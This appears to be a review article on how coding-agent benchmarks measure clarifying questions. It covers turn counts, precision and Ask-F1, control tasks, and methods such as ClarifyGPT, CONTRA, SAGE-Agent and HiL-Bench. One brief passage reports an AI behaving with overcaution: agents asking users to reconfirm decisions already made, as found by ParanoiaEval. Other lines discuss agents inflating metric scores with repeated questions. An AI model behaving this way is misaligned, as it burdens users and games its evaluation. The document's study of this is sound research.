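Claude Sonnet 4.5's average turn count is so low that the model must have written code without asking anything on at least 71% of the tasks, even if it asked only one question on each of the others. For GPT-5, the figure is at least 30%. Extended reasoning did not make Claude ask more.

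Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than there were gaps. Its TKQR is almost the highest in the table, although Fang and colleagues call it low and say it shows that many of the model's questions missed the key ones. Its ORA of 0.23 shows the excess more clearly.

DeepSeek-V3.2's ORA of 0.50 means that it often asked too few questions on some tasks and too many on others. Its average of 1.54 turns looks nearly perfect because these errors offset each other.

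### One message or several

Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference in ATC to how agents group their questions. From reading the conversations, they report that GPT-5 Coder tends to put its questions into one structured message, as B does. They describe Qwen2.5-Coder's approach as fragmented. It might ask about the data type in turn 1 and identify only in turn 3 that it also needs the sort order. They accept that asking one thing at a time can be sensible, since each message takes less effort to read, but they regard Qwen2.5-Coder's pattern as a failure to plan ahead.

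This account is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many conversations were read or how often each pattern occurred, and the account can't be confirmed from ATC. An agent that asks one key question per turn has an ATC of 1.5 on a task with two missing premises, because it resolves them in turns 1 and 2. GPT-5 Coder's average of 1.49 could therefore come from asking one question at a time on tasks with few missing premises. The average number of premises per task would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give it.

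A high ATC can also come from poor questions. In the "organize the list of items" example, which GPT-5 Coder settled with one message, Qwen2.5-Coder first asked, "What is the structure of the items?" and then, "How should I handle the ID?" It asked about the sort order only in its third turn. Either sending all three questions together or leaving out the first two would have saved two turns. To separate these causes, a benchmark could report the number of messages, the number of questions in each, and the number of messages without a hit. Agent C would have five messages with one question each, including one message without a hit.

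Later agents seem to group their questions more. In FDE-Bench, nearly all the requirements that the agents covered came up in the first exchange.

Grouping questions has a drawback, because the reply to one can make another unnecessary. If the shop owner says the amounts are numbers, the agent no longer needs to ask how to treat a text entry such as "about 200". An agent that sent both questions together has wasted some of the user's time.

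The CONTRA tests show roughly how large this trade-off is. Before the final step, the method had a list of questions that had passed all its checks. Averaged over the four models, that list covered 50% of the key questions, and 22% of the questions on it were hits. When the method instead picked questions one at a time, with a limit of five, it covered 38% of the key questions, and 45% of the questions it picked were hits. The limit of five accounts for some of the difference, and Fang and colleagues never sent the full list to a user. Still, asking everything at once would probably have found more of the missing requirements, though the user would have had a much longer list to read.

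### Scoring the outcome and the length together

Another approach is to subtract the cost of the dialogue from the value of its result. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, did this for ambiguous factual questions and product searches, though not for code:

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. The model loses more reward the more text it writes. It is also penalized for asking questions irrelevant to the ambiguity, asking questions after the meaning is already clear, and failing to answer within the limit of five questioning turns. Ta and colleagues then compare the model's reward with that of a reference program that chooses among the same possible questions and meanings, and they call the shortfall regret.

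On the factual questions, the model K2-V2 asked almost no questions, averaging 0.0019 turns, and understood the user correctly 39% of the time. A ranking by turns alone would put it first. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both succeeded about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 took 1.20 turns and Llama 4 Scout took 2.14. The combined score, or reward, was 0.66 for GPT-4.1 and 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout, so it separates two models with about the same success rate.

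The result depends heavily on how the length penalty is set. K2-Think V2 succeeded 74% of the time but had a reward of −4.24, mostly because of a penalty of 4.58. Under this scoring, a model that writes a lot can score lower than a brief one that is always wrong. The penalty depends on the amount of text, not the number of turns, so agent B would gain little by putting its four questions in one message if it used as many words as an agent that sent them separately.

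## Unnecessary questions: precision and tests on complete tasks

An agent could respond to the sorting request with a standard list of fifty questions that happens to include the four that matter. Its recall would be 1, and if it sent the whole list in one message, its efficiency-adjusted recall would also be 1, like agent B's. *SWE-Clar* sets no limit on the number of questions and deducts nothing for extra ones, so a long list can raise but not lower the score of an agent that keeps track of the replies. To detect unnecessary questions, a benchmark can score the share of questions that were needed, and it can include complete tasks to see whether the agent asks anyway.

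### Precision and Ask-F1

In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues combine precision (here, the share of questions that target a blocker) with recall in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent finds four of five blockers by asking fifty questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. A plain average would be 44%.

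The three agents from the sorting example score as follows if each thing they ask about counts as one question.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks about one premise | 1/1 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B: asks about all four in one message | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 | 1 |
| C: asks about all four and the Python version | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1 | 0.89 |

Trinh and colleagues say that Ask-F1 prevents agents from gaming the test by asking lots of questions, and it mostly does. But the published formula still counts a question as relevant if it is about a blocker the agent has already resolved, so an agent can raise its score by repeating good questions. If the fifty-question agent asked 46 more questions, all repeats of its four good ones, its precision would rise to 50/96, or 52%, and its Ask-F1 to 63%. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem in the CONTRA tests on ClarifyCodeBench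 by counting a question as a hit only if it matches a key question that the agent has not yet covered.

### What counts as one question

Agent B's perfect score depends on splitting its message into four questions. Under HiL-Bench's limit of one blocker per message, B would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, no better than agent A.

Counting the message as one question but giving credit for everything in it has the opposite problem, because B could also ask about the Python version, or anything else, without losing precision. The questions in even a short message can be hard to count. In ClarEval's "organize the list" example, GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Li and colleagues treat this as one successful question, but a stricter judge might count two.

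Question counts can also understate how much a user has to answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions about incomplete bug reports. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5 and 5.2 for GPT-5 nano. But a single numbered question from GPT-5 nano covered the build commands, the use of two build tools, the sequence of file conversions and any custom scripts.

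### Complete tasks as a control

A test made only of incomplete tasks can't distinguish an agent that notices gaps from one that always asks. All 300 HiL-Bench tasks contain blockers, for example, so the benchmark's precision scores don't show what an agent would do with a request that needs no questions. Measuring that requires fully specified control tasks. The false-positive rate is the share of these controls on which the agent asks at least one question.

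*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, either in full or as a GPT-4o summary that left out much of the detail. A moderate prompt told the agents to check that they had all the necessary information before proceeding. A strong prompt told them that asking questions was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent asked a question.

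| Model | Complete, moderate prompt | Incomplete, moderate prompt | Complete, strong prompt | Incomplete, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 58% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 24% | 91% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2% | 10% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8% | 17% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the moderate prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B both asked questions on 91% of the incomplete reports. Only the results on complete reports show that Llama asked almost regardless of what it was given. Qwen 3 Coder had a false-positive rate of zero because it never asked anything, so this rate is only useful alongside a measure of how often a model fails to ask about missing information. These models are old, and their results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

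The test was also fairly easy, because the summaries were so bare that an agent could have told the two kinds of report apart by their style. LHAW's benign items, which lack a detail that turned out not to matter, would be a harder control. Some "complete" reports may not be complete, given the flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that asked about functionality missing from the description would be right to ask, but its question would be scored as a false positive.

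Asking about something the agent could look up is a borderline case. The agents in *Ambig-SWE* asked which files to change in 9% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, although they could have searched the code. Five of the six models fixed a larger share of the bugs when they got this information. Claude Haiku 3.5, for instance, fixed 37% with it and 25% without it. An avoidable question can still help, although the bugs in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

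Agents have less reason to ask about a decision the user has already made. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of excessive caution in coding agents, found that agents asked users to reconfirm such decisions. The agents completed 88% to 98% of the tasks, so the problem did not show up in their completion rates.

### ClarifyGPT: asking when programs disagree

One way to avoid needless questions is to have the model write several programs for the same request and ask only if they behave differently. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an exercise from MBPP: "Write a function to sort a list of elements." GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every request, asked five about this one. One was which programming language to use, although the exercise included the first line of a Python function. ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be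 ascending or descending.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs. A simple program makes many more by changing them slightly, such as adding 1 to a number or removing part of a string.
2. The model writes several programs for the request, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on these inputs.
3. If the outputs are identical, ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
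4. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs by output and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.

With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT judged 140 of 427 MBPP problems to be ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each.

The last step is weak because programs can also disagree when one of them has a bug. Suppose the sorting request is complete, and each program has an independent 10% chance of a bug that changes its output. With five programs, at least one would have such a bug about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and the method would then ask a needless question.

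The test inputs can cause false alarms too. One HumanEval problem accepts only strings with balanced parentheses. Removing part of a string can unbalance them, and correct programs may then give different outputs because the request doesn't specify how to handle such input. The method can also miss real gaps, because a model may make the same assumption in every program, as Richter and Papadakis found.

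### CONTRA: testing each question

CONTRA, from October 2026, compares programs written for different answers to the same question. For the sorting request, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Propose questions.** Over several rounds, the model lists possible questions, both with its earlier list in view and from scratch, and merges duplicates. It stops after two rounds with nothing new or at a preset limit. It then writes two plausible answers to each question, such as "smallest first" and "largest first".
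2. **Drop irrelevant questions.** The Python version goes, because it isn't about what the program should do.
3. **Drop questions already answered.** "Which field should I sort by?" goes, because the request says "by amount". The model has to cite words in the request that support one answer and rule out the other.
4. **Compare the programs.** The model writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
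5. **Ask or stop.** The model picks one of the remaining questions, reads the reply, and decides whether it still needs to ask another.

In step 4, the three programs written for "largest first" would reverse the order produced by the other three, so CONTRA would keep the question about direction. A bug in one program would not change this result, because the other two in its group would form the majority.

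However, the comparison can miss real gaps because the shared inputs must be valid under both answers. If the question is "Can the list be empty?" and one answer is no, CONTRA can't test an empty list and would probably drop the question. It would keep "What should the function return for an empty list?", so whether it keeps a question about a real gap can depend on the wording.

A difference in output also doesn't prove the question is worth asking, since the second answer may be one no sensible user would give. Most questions that passed step 4 were not in ClarifyCodeBench's key, though some may have been reasonable.

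The checks remove many poor questions. With GPT-5-mini, the full method had a precision of 36%. Precision fell to 31% without the relevance check, 28% without the program comparison, and 26% without the check for questions already answered. Leaving out that last check also lowered recall from 35% to 32%, probably because needless questions took up some of the five allowed per task.

Running six programs for every remaining question takes a lot of computing. A variant called CONTRA-Flash uses less by picking one question first and checking only that one, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than two points for three of the four models tested, but fell from 50% to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

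### Results on ClarifyCodeBench

Fang and colleagues describe their test set as ClarifyCodeBench's 419 incomplete tasks plus 80 complete ones. Questions about the complete tasks count against precision.

| Model | Precision, direct prompt | Recall, direct prompt | Precision, CONTRA | Recall, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 14% | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 15% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok 4.5 | 42% | 16% | 37% | 37% |
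| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 32% | 59% | 44% |

When prompted directly, GPT-5.5 asked good questions but very few. CONTRA more than doubled GPT-5.5's recall but lowered its precision by nine points.

The number of questions the models asked can also be calculated from precision, recall and the total number of key questions. The 419 tasks have 690 key questions, but every published recall figure matches a whole number of hits out of 463, and the pass rates in the same paper fit 328 tasks. The results therefore probably come from a subset of the incomplete tasks, so the calculation uses 463 as the total. The comparison between methods isn't affected if all of them ran on the same subset.

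The next table combines the four models' results. It includes a method from *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) that has a second agent review what the first is about to do and ask for clarification if necessary.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions asked | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 42% | 19% | 25% | 944 | 357 |
| Ask or Assume | 33% | 24% | 27% | 1,387 | 437 |
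| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 20% | 3,275 | 524 |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 41% | 1,592 | 704 |

*The percentages are averages of the four models' scores. The last two columns are totals calculated from the published percentages.*

ClarifyGPT found more of the missing requirements than direct prompting but asked more than three times as many questions, so its F1 was lower. CONTRA found more than ClarifyGPT with half as many questions. This large improvement comes from a single benchmark, built by many of the same researchers. The benchmark's contest problems also suit CONTRA, which needs short programs whose outputs it can compare. It is less clear how well step 4 would work on a web page or a large existing project.

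### Comparison with Claude Code and OpenHands

Fang and colleagues also compared CONTRA with the harnesses Claude Code and OpenHands, using the model Qwen3.8-27B for all three. The question counts are again calculated from the percentages.

| System | Questions asked | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 139 | 29 | 21% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
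| OpenHands | 272 | 39 | 14% | 8% | 11% | 32.5% |
| CONTRA | 504 | 96 | 19% | 21% | 20% | 5% |

OpenHands asked questions on about 26 of the 80 complete tasks, while Claude Code and CONTRA each asked on about four. With so few tasks, their measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 12%.

CONTRA and Claude Code had equal false-positive rates, but CONTRA asked 408 questions that were not hits, compared with 110 for Claude Code. At most 20 of CONTRA's 408 were about complete tasks, because it asked about four such tasks and could ask no more than five questions on each. Nearly all of the 408 were therefore about tasks with missing requirements, and the false-positive rate doesn't count those questions.

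Precision has a different limitation, because it depends on the ratio of incomplete to complete tasks. Suppose an agent asks one useful question about every incomplete task and one needless question about a third of complete tasks. With 100 incomplete and 30 complete tasks, its precision is 100/110, or 91%. With 100 incomplete and 900 complete tasks, its precision is 100/400, or 25%, although the agent behaves the same way. The false-positive rate is one third in both cases.

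CONTRA is also available as a Claude Code plugin that lists the agent's decisions after it has written the code, so the user can review them without being interrupted. In a test on 40 changes to Python projects, each to a single function, the plugin listed 262 decisions, an average of between six and seven to read per change. Of these, 116 were missing from the agent's own report. A list of decisions needs a precision score as much as a set of questions does, but Fang and colleagues did not measure how many of the decisions a developer would want to see.

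### The trade-off built into F1

F1 contains a fixed rule about when another question is worth asking. If each hit covers one new item, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (questions asked + items in the key).

One more question therefore raises F1, on average, if its chance of a new hit is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.10 gains from any question with more than a 5% chance of a hit, while an agent with an F1 of 0.80 needs more than a 40% chance. The threshold is lowest for the agents that are worst at asking, and it doesn't depend on what the user wants.

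CONTRA, for example, asked 365 more questions than Claude Code and got 67 more hits, so the extra questions had a hit rate of 18%. This was enough to double F1, but it meant between four and five extra misses for every extra requirement found. That might be acceptable to someone commissioning a payment system but not to someone who wants a quick script. F1 also gives equal credit for finding the sort direction and the rule for ties, though a mistake about direction would spoil far more of the output.

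Trinh and colleagues use a different trade-off to train a model to ask better questions. The model gains 0.3 points for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker. At the end, it also gains the share of blockers it found. The agent that found four of five blockers with fifty questions would score 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, below the 0 for an agent that asked nothing. Ask-F1 reverses this ranking, giving the first agent 14.5% and the second 0. Trinh and colleagues chose the training weights to encourage exploration while discouraging noise, and did not base them on measurements of how much a question burdens a user.

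## When a question is worth its cost

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much time and attention it takes from the user, and on what would happen if the agent guessed instead. Turn counts measure neither. A question that takes five seconds to answer adds as much to the count as one that pulls the user out of other work.

### What questions and wrong guesses cost

The user has to read and answer a question, and the agent may sit idle while it waits. The interruption itself can waste more time than either. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which developers took 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30–60 minutes during architecture and security work. A user who is still watching the agent probably loses much less time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026),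 Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. But the longest runs last over 45 minutes, and by then the user has probably moved on to something else.

Noticing a wrong guess, explaining it and redoing the work all take time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) analyzed 67 survey answers about what took up people's time when they used coding agents. Wrong or low-quality output came up in 49% of the answers, prompting and steering in 21%, and checking the output in 18%. In the SWE-chat sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the users' saved changes. Some of the rest was presumably buggy or experimental, so asking a question first would not have kept all of it from being discarded.

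### A simple rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *E* the cost of the error and *Q* the cost of the question. Guessing costs *p* × *E* on average. Asking costs *Q*, if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

p × E > Q.

Suppose the sorting request is for a throwaway script, and the agent is 60% sure that the user wants the largest amounts first. If the agent guesses wrong, the user will see the mistake at once and can have the order reversed in a minute.

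Suppose the agent is changing the shop's database to store amounts as numbers instead of text. Some entries, such as "about 200", aren't numbers. The agent is 95% sure the owner wants those left blank. If it's wrong, someone will have to recover the old entries from a backup and match them to newer orders.

| | Sort order in a script | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong guess (*p*) | 40% | 5% |
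| Cost of the error (*E*) | 1 minute | 8 hours |
| Average cost of guessing (*p* × *E*) | 0.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Cost of the question (*Q*) | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cheaper choice | Guess | Ask |

*All the numbers are illustrative.*

The agent should guess in the case where it is less sure and ask in the case where it is more sure. A rule based only on confidence, such as "ask when less than 80% sure", would get both cases wrong.

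The agent can also make a wrong guess quicker to undo by keeping a copy of the old text column. Undoing it might then take 20 minutes instead of 8 hours. Guessing would then add only one minute of repair time on average, so the agent should guess and tell the owner what it did.

Grouping questions also reduces the total time they take. Suppose an interruption takes ten minutes and each question takes another minute to answer. Agent B's four questions take 14 minutes in one message, but 44 minutes in four separate messages. Once the agent has a good reason to interrupt, an extra question in the same message only has to be worth the one minute it takes to answer.

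The published turn measures capture part of what makes a question worth asking. ATC and EAR both improve when an agent settles things in fewer exchanges, which roughly reflects how often it interrupts the user. They leave out the time the user spends reading, answering and waiting, and what the user was doing when the question arrived. ATC ignores wrong guesses, and EAR deducts as much for an unasked question about sort order as for one that could have prevented the loss of a column of data. F1 also uses fixed weights for precision and recall.

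### The value of information

The rule above is a simple case of the expected value of information, an idea from decision theory that dates from the 1960s. The value of a question is how much better the agent's decision will be, on average, once it has the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this as

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

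and have the agent ask only if the value exceeds the question's cost. In the migration example, the answer would save 24 minutes on average, so the question is worth 24 − 15 = 9 minutes. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same program.

Some other methods choose the question that most reduces the agent's uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that this is a special case, in which questions are free and reducing uncertainty is the only goal. These methods would choose the question about the script over the one about the migration, because it resolves 0.97 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.29.

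Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They valued a correct diagnosis ten times as highly as a correct animal guess. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They call it parameter-free, but they chose the value of each result and the penalty for each question, both of which a coding agent would have to estimate.

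### Choosing questions for tool calls

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the idea to agents that use software tools. A tool call is a command with named settings, so the agent can treat missing information as a list of blank settings. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes tool calls that fit the request and leaves unknown settings blank.
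2. The agent estimates how likely each proposed call is to be right. A blank setting with three possible values, for example, multiplies the probability by 1/3.
3. The model writes some possible questions. The agent scores each by how much the answer would raise the probability of the best call, on average. This is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI.
4. The agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for each time it has already asked about the same setting.
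5. It asks the question with the highest score. If that score is less than a tenth of the best call's probability, it makes the call instead.

Suppose a sorting tool has two possible directions and three ways to handle ties, giving six combinations, each with probability 1/6. Learning the direction raises the best call's probability to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. Learning how to handle ties raises it to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. SAGE-Agent would therefore ask about ties first, although a wrong direction would usually make more of the output wrong.

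This happens because the score treats all wrong calls as equally bad. The penalty in step 4 also applies only to repeated topics, so it doesn't represent the user's time. SAGE-Agent would treat the script and the migration alike if the probabilities were the same.

Suri and colleagues tested it on requests involving documents, vehicle controls, stocks, travel and files. The table shows the results for ambiguous requests with GPT-4o. A tool call counts as correct only if its settings are also correct.

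| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| ProCOT | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Basic agent given the tools' settings | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The drop in questions is large and also appears with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The four-point lead in correct calls is less certain. If the published spreads are standard deviations across tasks, chance could plausibly explain the lead.

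SAGE-Agent also asked an average of 1.08 questions about requests that were already complete, not much below the 1.39 it asked about ambiguous ones. Suri and colleagues nevertheless describe 1.08 as close to the ideal of zero. The method seems better at avoiding poor questions than at recognizing when it doesn't need to ask any.

In a test on 70 requests of each type, raising the penalty for repeated topics from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% to 27%, while accuracy changed by less than 3%.

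The same probabilities can help train a model. Suri and colleagues gave models more reward for confident, correct tool calls and for questions asked when uncertainty was high. In the published version (Suri and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 36.5% to 65.2% accuracy at choosing whether to ask, call a tool, answer directly or decline. Ordinary training on the same examples reached 55.0%, so the new reward accounts for about ten points of the gain. Under two other scoring methods for the same test, the total gains were only one and five points.

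### How the value changes during a task

An answer is usually worth less once the agent has built on a guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, from May 2026, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) express this as a limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the missing information)

They measured the decline on 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW. The agents couldn't ask questions. The missing detail arrived in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message came 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model took with complete instructions. In other runs, the agents had the full instructions from the start or never received the detail. The experiment included over 6,000 runs across four models.

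According to the paper's abstract, clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, clarifying inputs keeps its value until about halfway, and any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The detailed results only partly support these claims. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
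|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Inputs, MCP-Atlas | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Inputs, SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraints, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

The value of answers about goals falls steeply only on MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark, and that result comes from 18 combinations of task and model. Answers about inputs lost most of their value there by 30%, and their lead at 50% is less than one extra success in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark, even an answer at 90% did better than no answer.

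A coding agent can often go back and edit its files, which may explain why late answers still helped. But some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point. This makes the decline look flatter than it would on longer tasks. The exact percentages are also uncertain because each SWE-Bench Pro figure is based on only 12 to 31 combinations.

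Late answers did waste work. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the answer arrived at the 10% point, the agent had already taken an average of 0.7 actions that had no counterpart in the fully informed runs. At the 90% point, the average was 10.4. The agent may still have learned something useful from some of those actions.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions during office tasks and warned them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Questions asked this late can still be useful, but the agent may have to redo part of its work.

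*SWE-Clar* gives stronger evidence for asking before coding. Li and colleagues compared agents that had to ask all their questions before coding with agents that could alternate between the two. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the tasks when it asked first and 26% when it alternated. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%, respectively. The alternating agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused their old assumptions with the new answers. Luna and Flash were the two lowest-scoring models in the main comparison (Luna tied with Kimi K3), and stronger models might be better at telling assumptions from answers.

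An agent can't settle every requirement by asking questions at the start. In the real freelance conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up after the first quarter of the conversation.

### Questions and interruptions in real use

Studies of Claude Code disagree about whether the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does in a sample of 500,000 sessions, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%.

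Baumann and colleagues note that their figure for questions is much lower than Anthropic's. Their data come from open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, and the two studies may also count questions differently. Neither study shows how many of the questions were necessary.

In Anthropic's data, only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions, so they sometimes provide information that the agent could have asked for.

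Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts in SWE-chat. These objections include reports of code that didn't work, which a question about requirements may not have prevented. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers, found that misunderstandings are a common reason to step in. Most of the developers said that agents reduced their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding.

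More questions could add to that burden without getting careful answers. Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In those cases the agent was asking for permission, but users might answer frequent questions about requirements just as carelessly.

There is less evidence on whether users can answer an agent's questions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This suggests that users are better able to answer questions about the result they want than about the code, although some may prefer to leave the code to the agent.

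Asking fewer questions may work as well as asking more, if the questions are useful and users can answer them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model, CLARITI, to favor such questions. With its help, an agent fixed the bugs in 36.8% of the incomplete reports, about the same as with GPT-5's longer lists of questions. The answers came from a simulated user, so this still needs testing with people.

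The rule can account for the risk that the user can't answer by multiplying the benefit by the chance of a useful answer. If the shop owner has only a 50% chance of understanding the migration question, asking saves 12 minutes on average but takes 15. The agent would do better to keep a copy of the old column, or to ask in plainer words: "Some orders have an amount like 'about 200'. Should I leave those blank or keep the text?"

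## Gaps that appear only after work has begun: HiL-Bench

A request can look complete until the agent opens the code or database it refers to. Suppose the shop owner asks for a list of orders sorted by amount, largest first, and the agent finds three columns in the database: `amount_net`, `amount_gross` and `amount_paid`. The request now has three possible meanings. The agent has to notice this in the middle of the job, when it would be easy to pick a column and carry on.

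HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published on April 13, 2026, tests agents on gaps that appear only after work has begun. One of its database tasks calls for filtering records by their "overall" rating, but the database has seven rating columns with similar labels. One of its software tasks involves a parser, which is code that extracts data from text, and the request doesn't specify what value the parser should return when it fails. A programmer may not notice that omission until writing the code that handles failures.

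### What counts as a blocker

The benchmark has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a collection of questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. Annotators gave each task three to five blockers, 1,131 in total. To create them, they could delete or blur part of the request, or change the code, the database contents, or the notes that explain the database and the business behind it. The rules prohibit placeholders such as "TODO", which would give a gap away. Each software project's change history is collapsed into a single entry, so the agent can't look up the answer in an older version.

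| Type | Software blockers | Database blockers | Software example | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 205 | 271 | The parser's return value after a failure | Which of seven columns holds the "overall" rating |
| Ambiguous | 161 | 247 | Handle the "epoch", an optional part of a version number, "appropriately" | What period counts as the "early days of the platform" |
| Contradictory | 167 | 80 | Keep the details in a web link that show who referred the visitor, but also strip the link clean | Find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric |

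Every blocker has to meet seven criteria, and Trinh and colleagues reject any that fails one.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly occur in real engineering or data work. |
| Criticality | A solution that ignores the gap would be wrong or unusable. |
| Objectivity | There is one exact answer, such as a particular separator between values. |
| Vast search space | The agent can't get the answer by guessing or by trying the options. |
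| Independence | The answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another. |
| No contamination | Nothing the agent can read contains or implies the answer. |
| Not contrived | The gap grows out of the existing task, and a reasonable engineer would think of it. |

The fourth criterion excludes common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer could guess them. The fourth and sixth criteria together address the main weakness of the ClarifyCodeBench and ClarEval answer keys, which is that the remaining text or an obvious default sometimes fills the gap.

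An agent could guess a single blocker correctly by chance, since seven columns are few to choose from and some of the other published examples have even fewer plausible answers. But it has to get every blocker in a task right. If a task has four blockers with three plausible answers each, random guesses will all be right only once in 81 attempts on average.

Each finished task goes through two automated checks. In the first, reference models attempt the task without being able to ask questions, and they may pass at most 5% of the time. In the second, the models get all the answers at the start, and at least one model must pass about 85% to 90% of the time.

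### Looking before asking

Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent could spot the blockers from the request alone. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and let it ask questions, but it couldn't inspect the tables, run queries or look up business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

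This is good evidence that an agent has to explore before it can ask about most of these gaps, at least in database work. However, Trinh and colleagues report the test for only one model and didn't repeat it on the software tasks. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the model couldn't do the task properly without seeing the database, and so put less effort into its questions.

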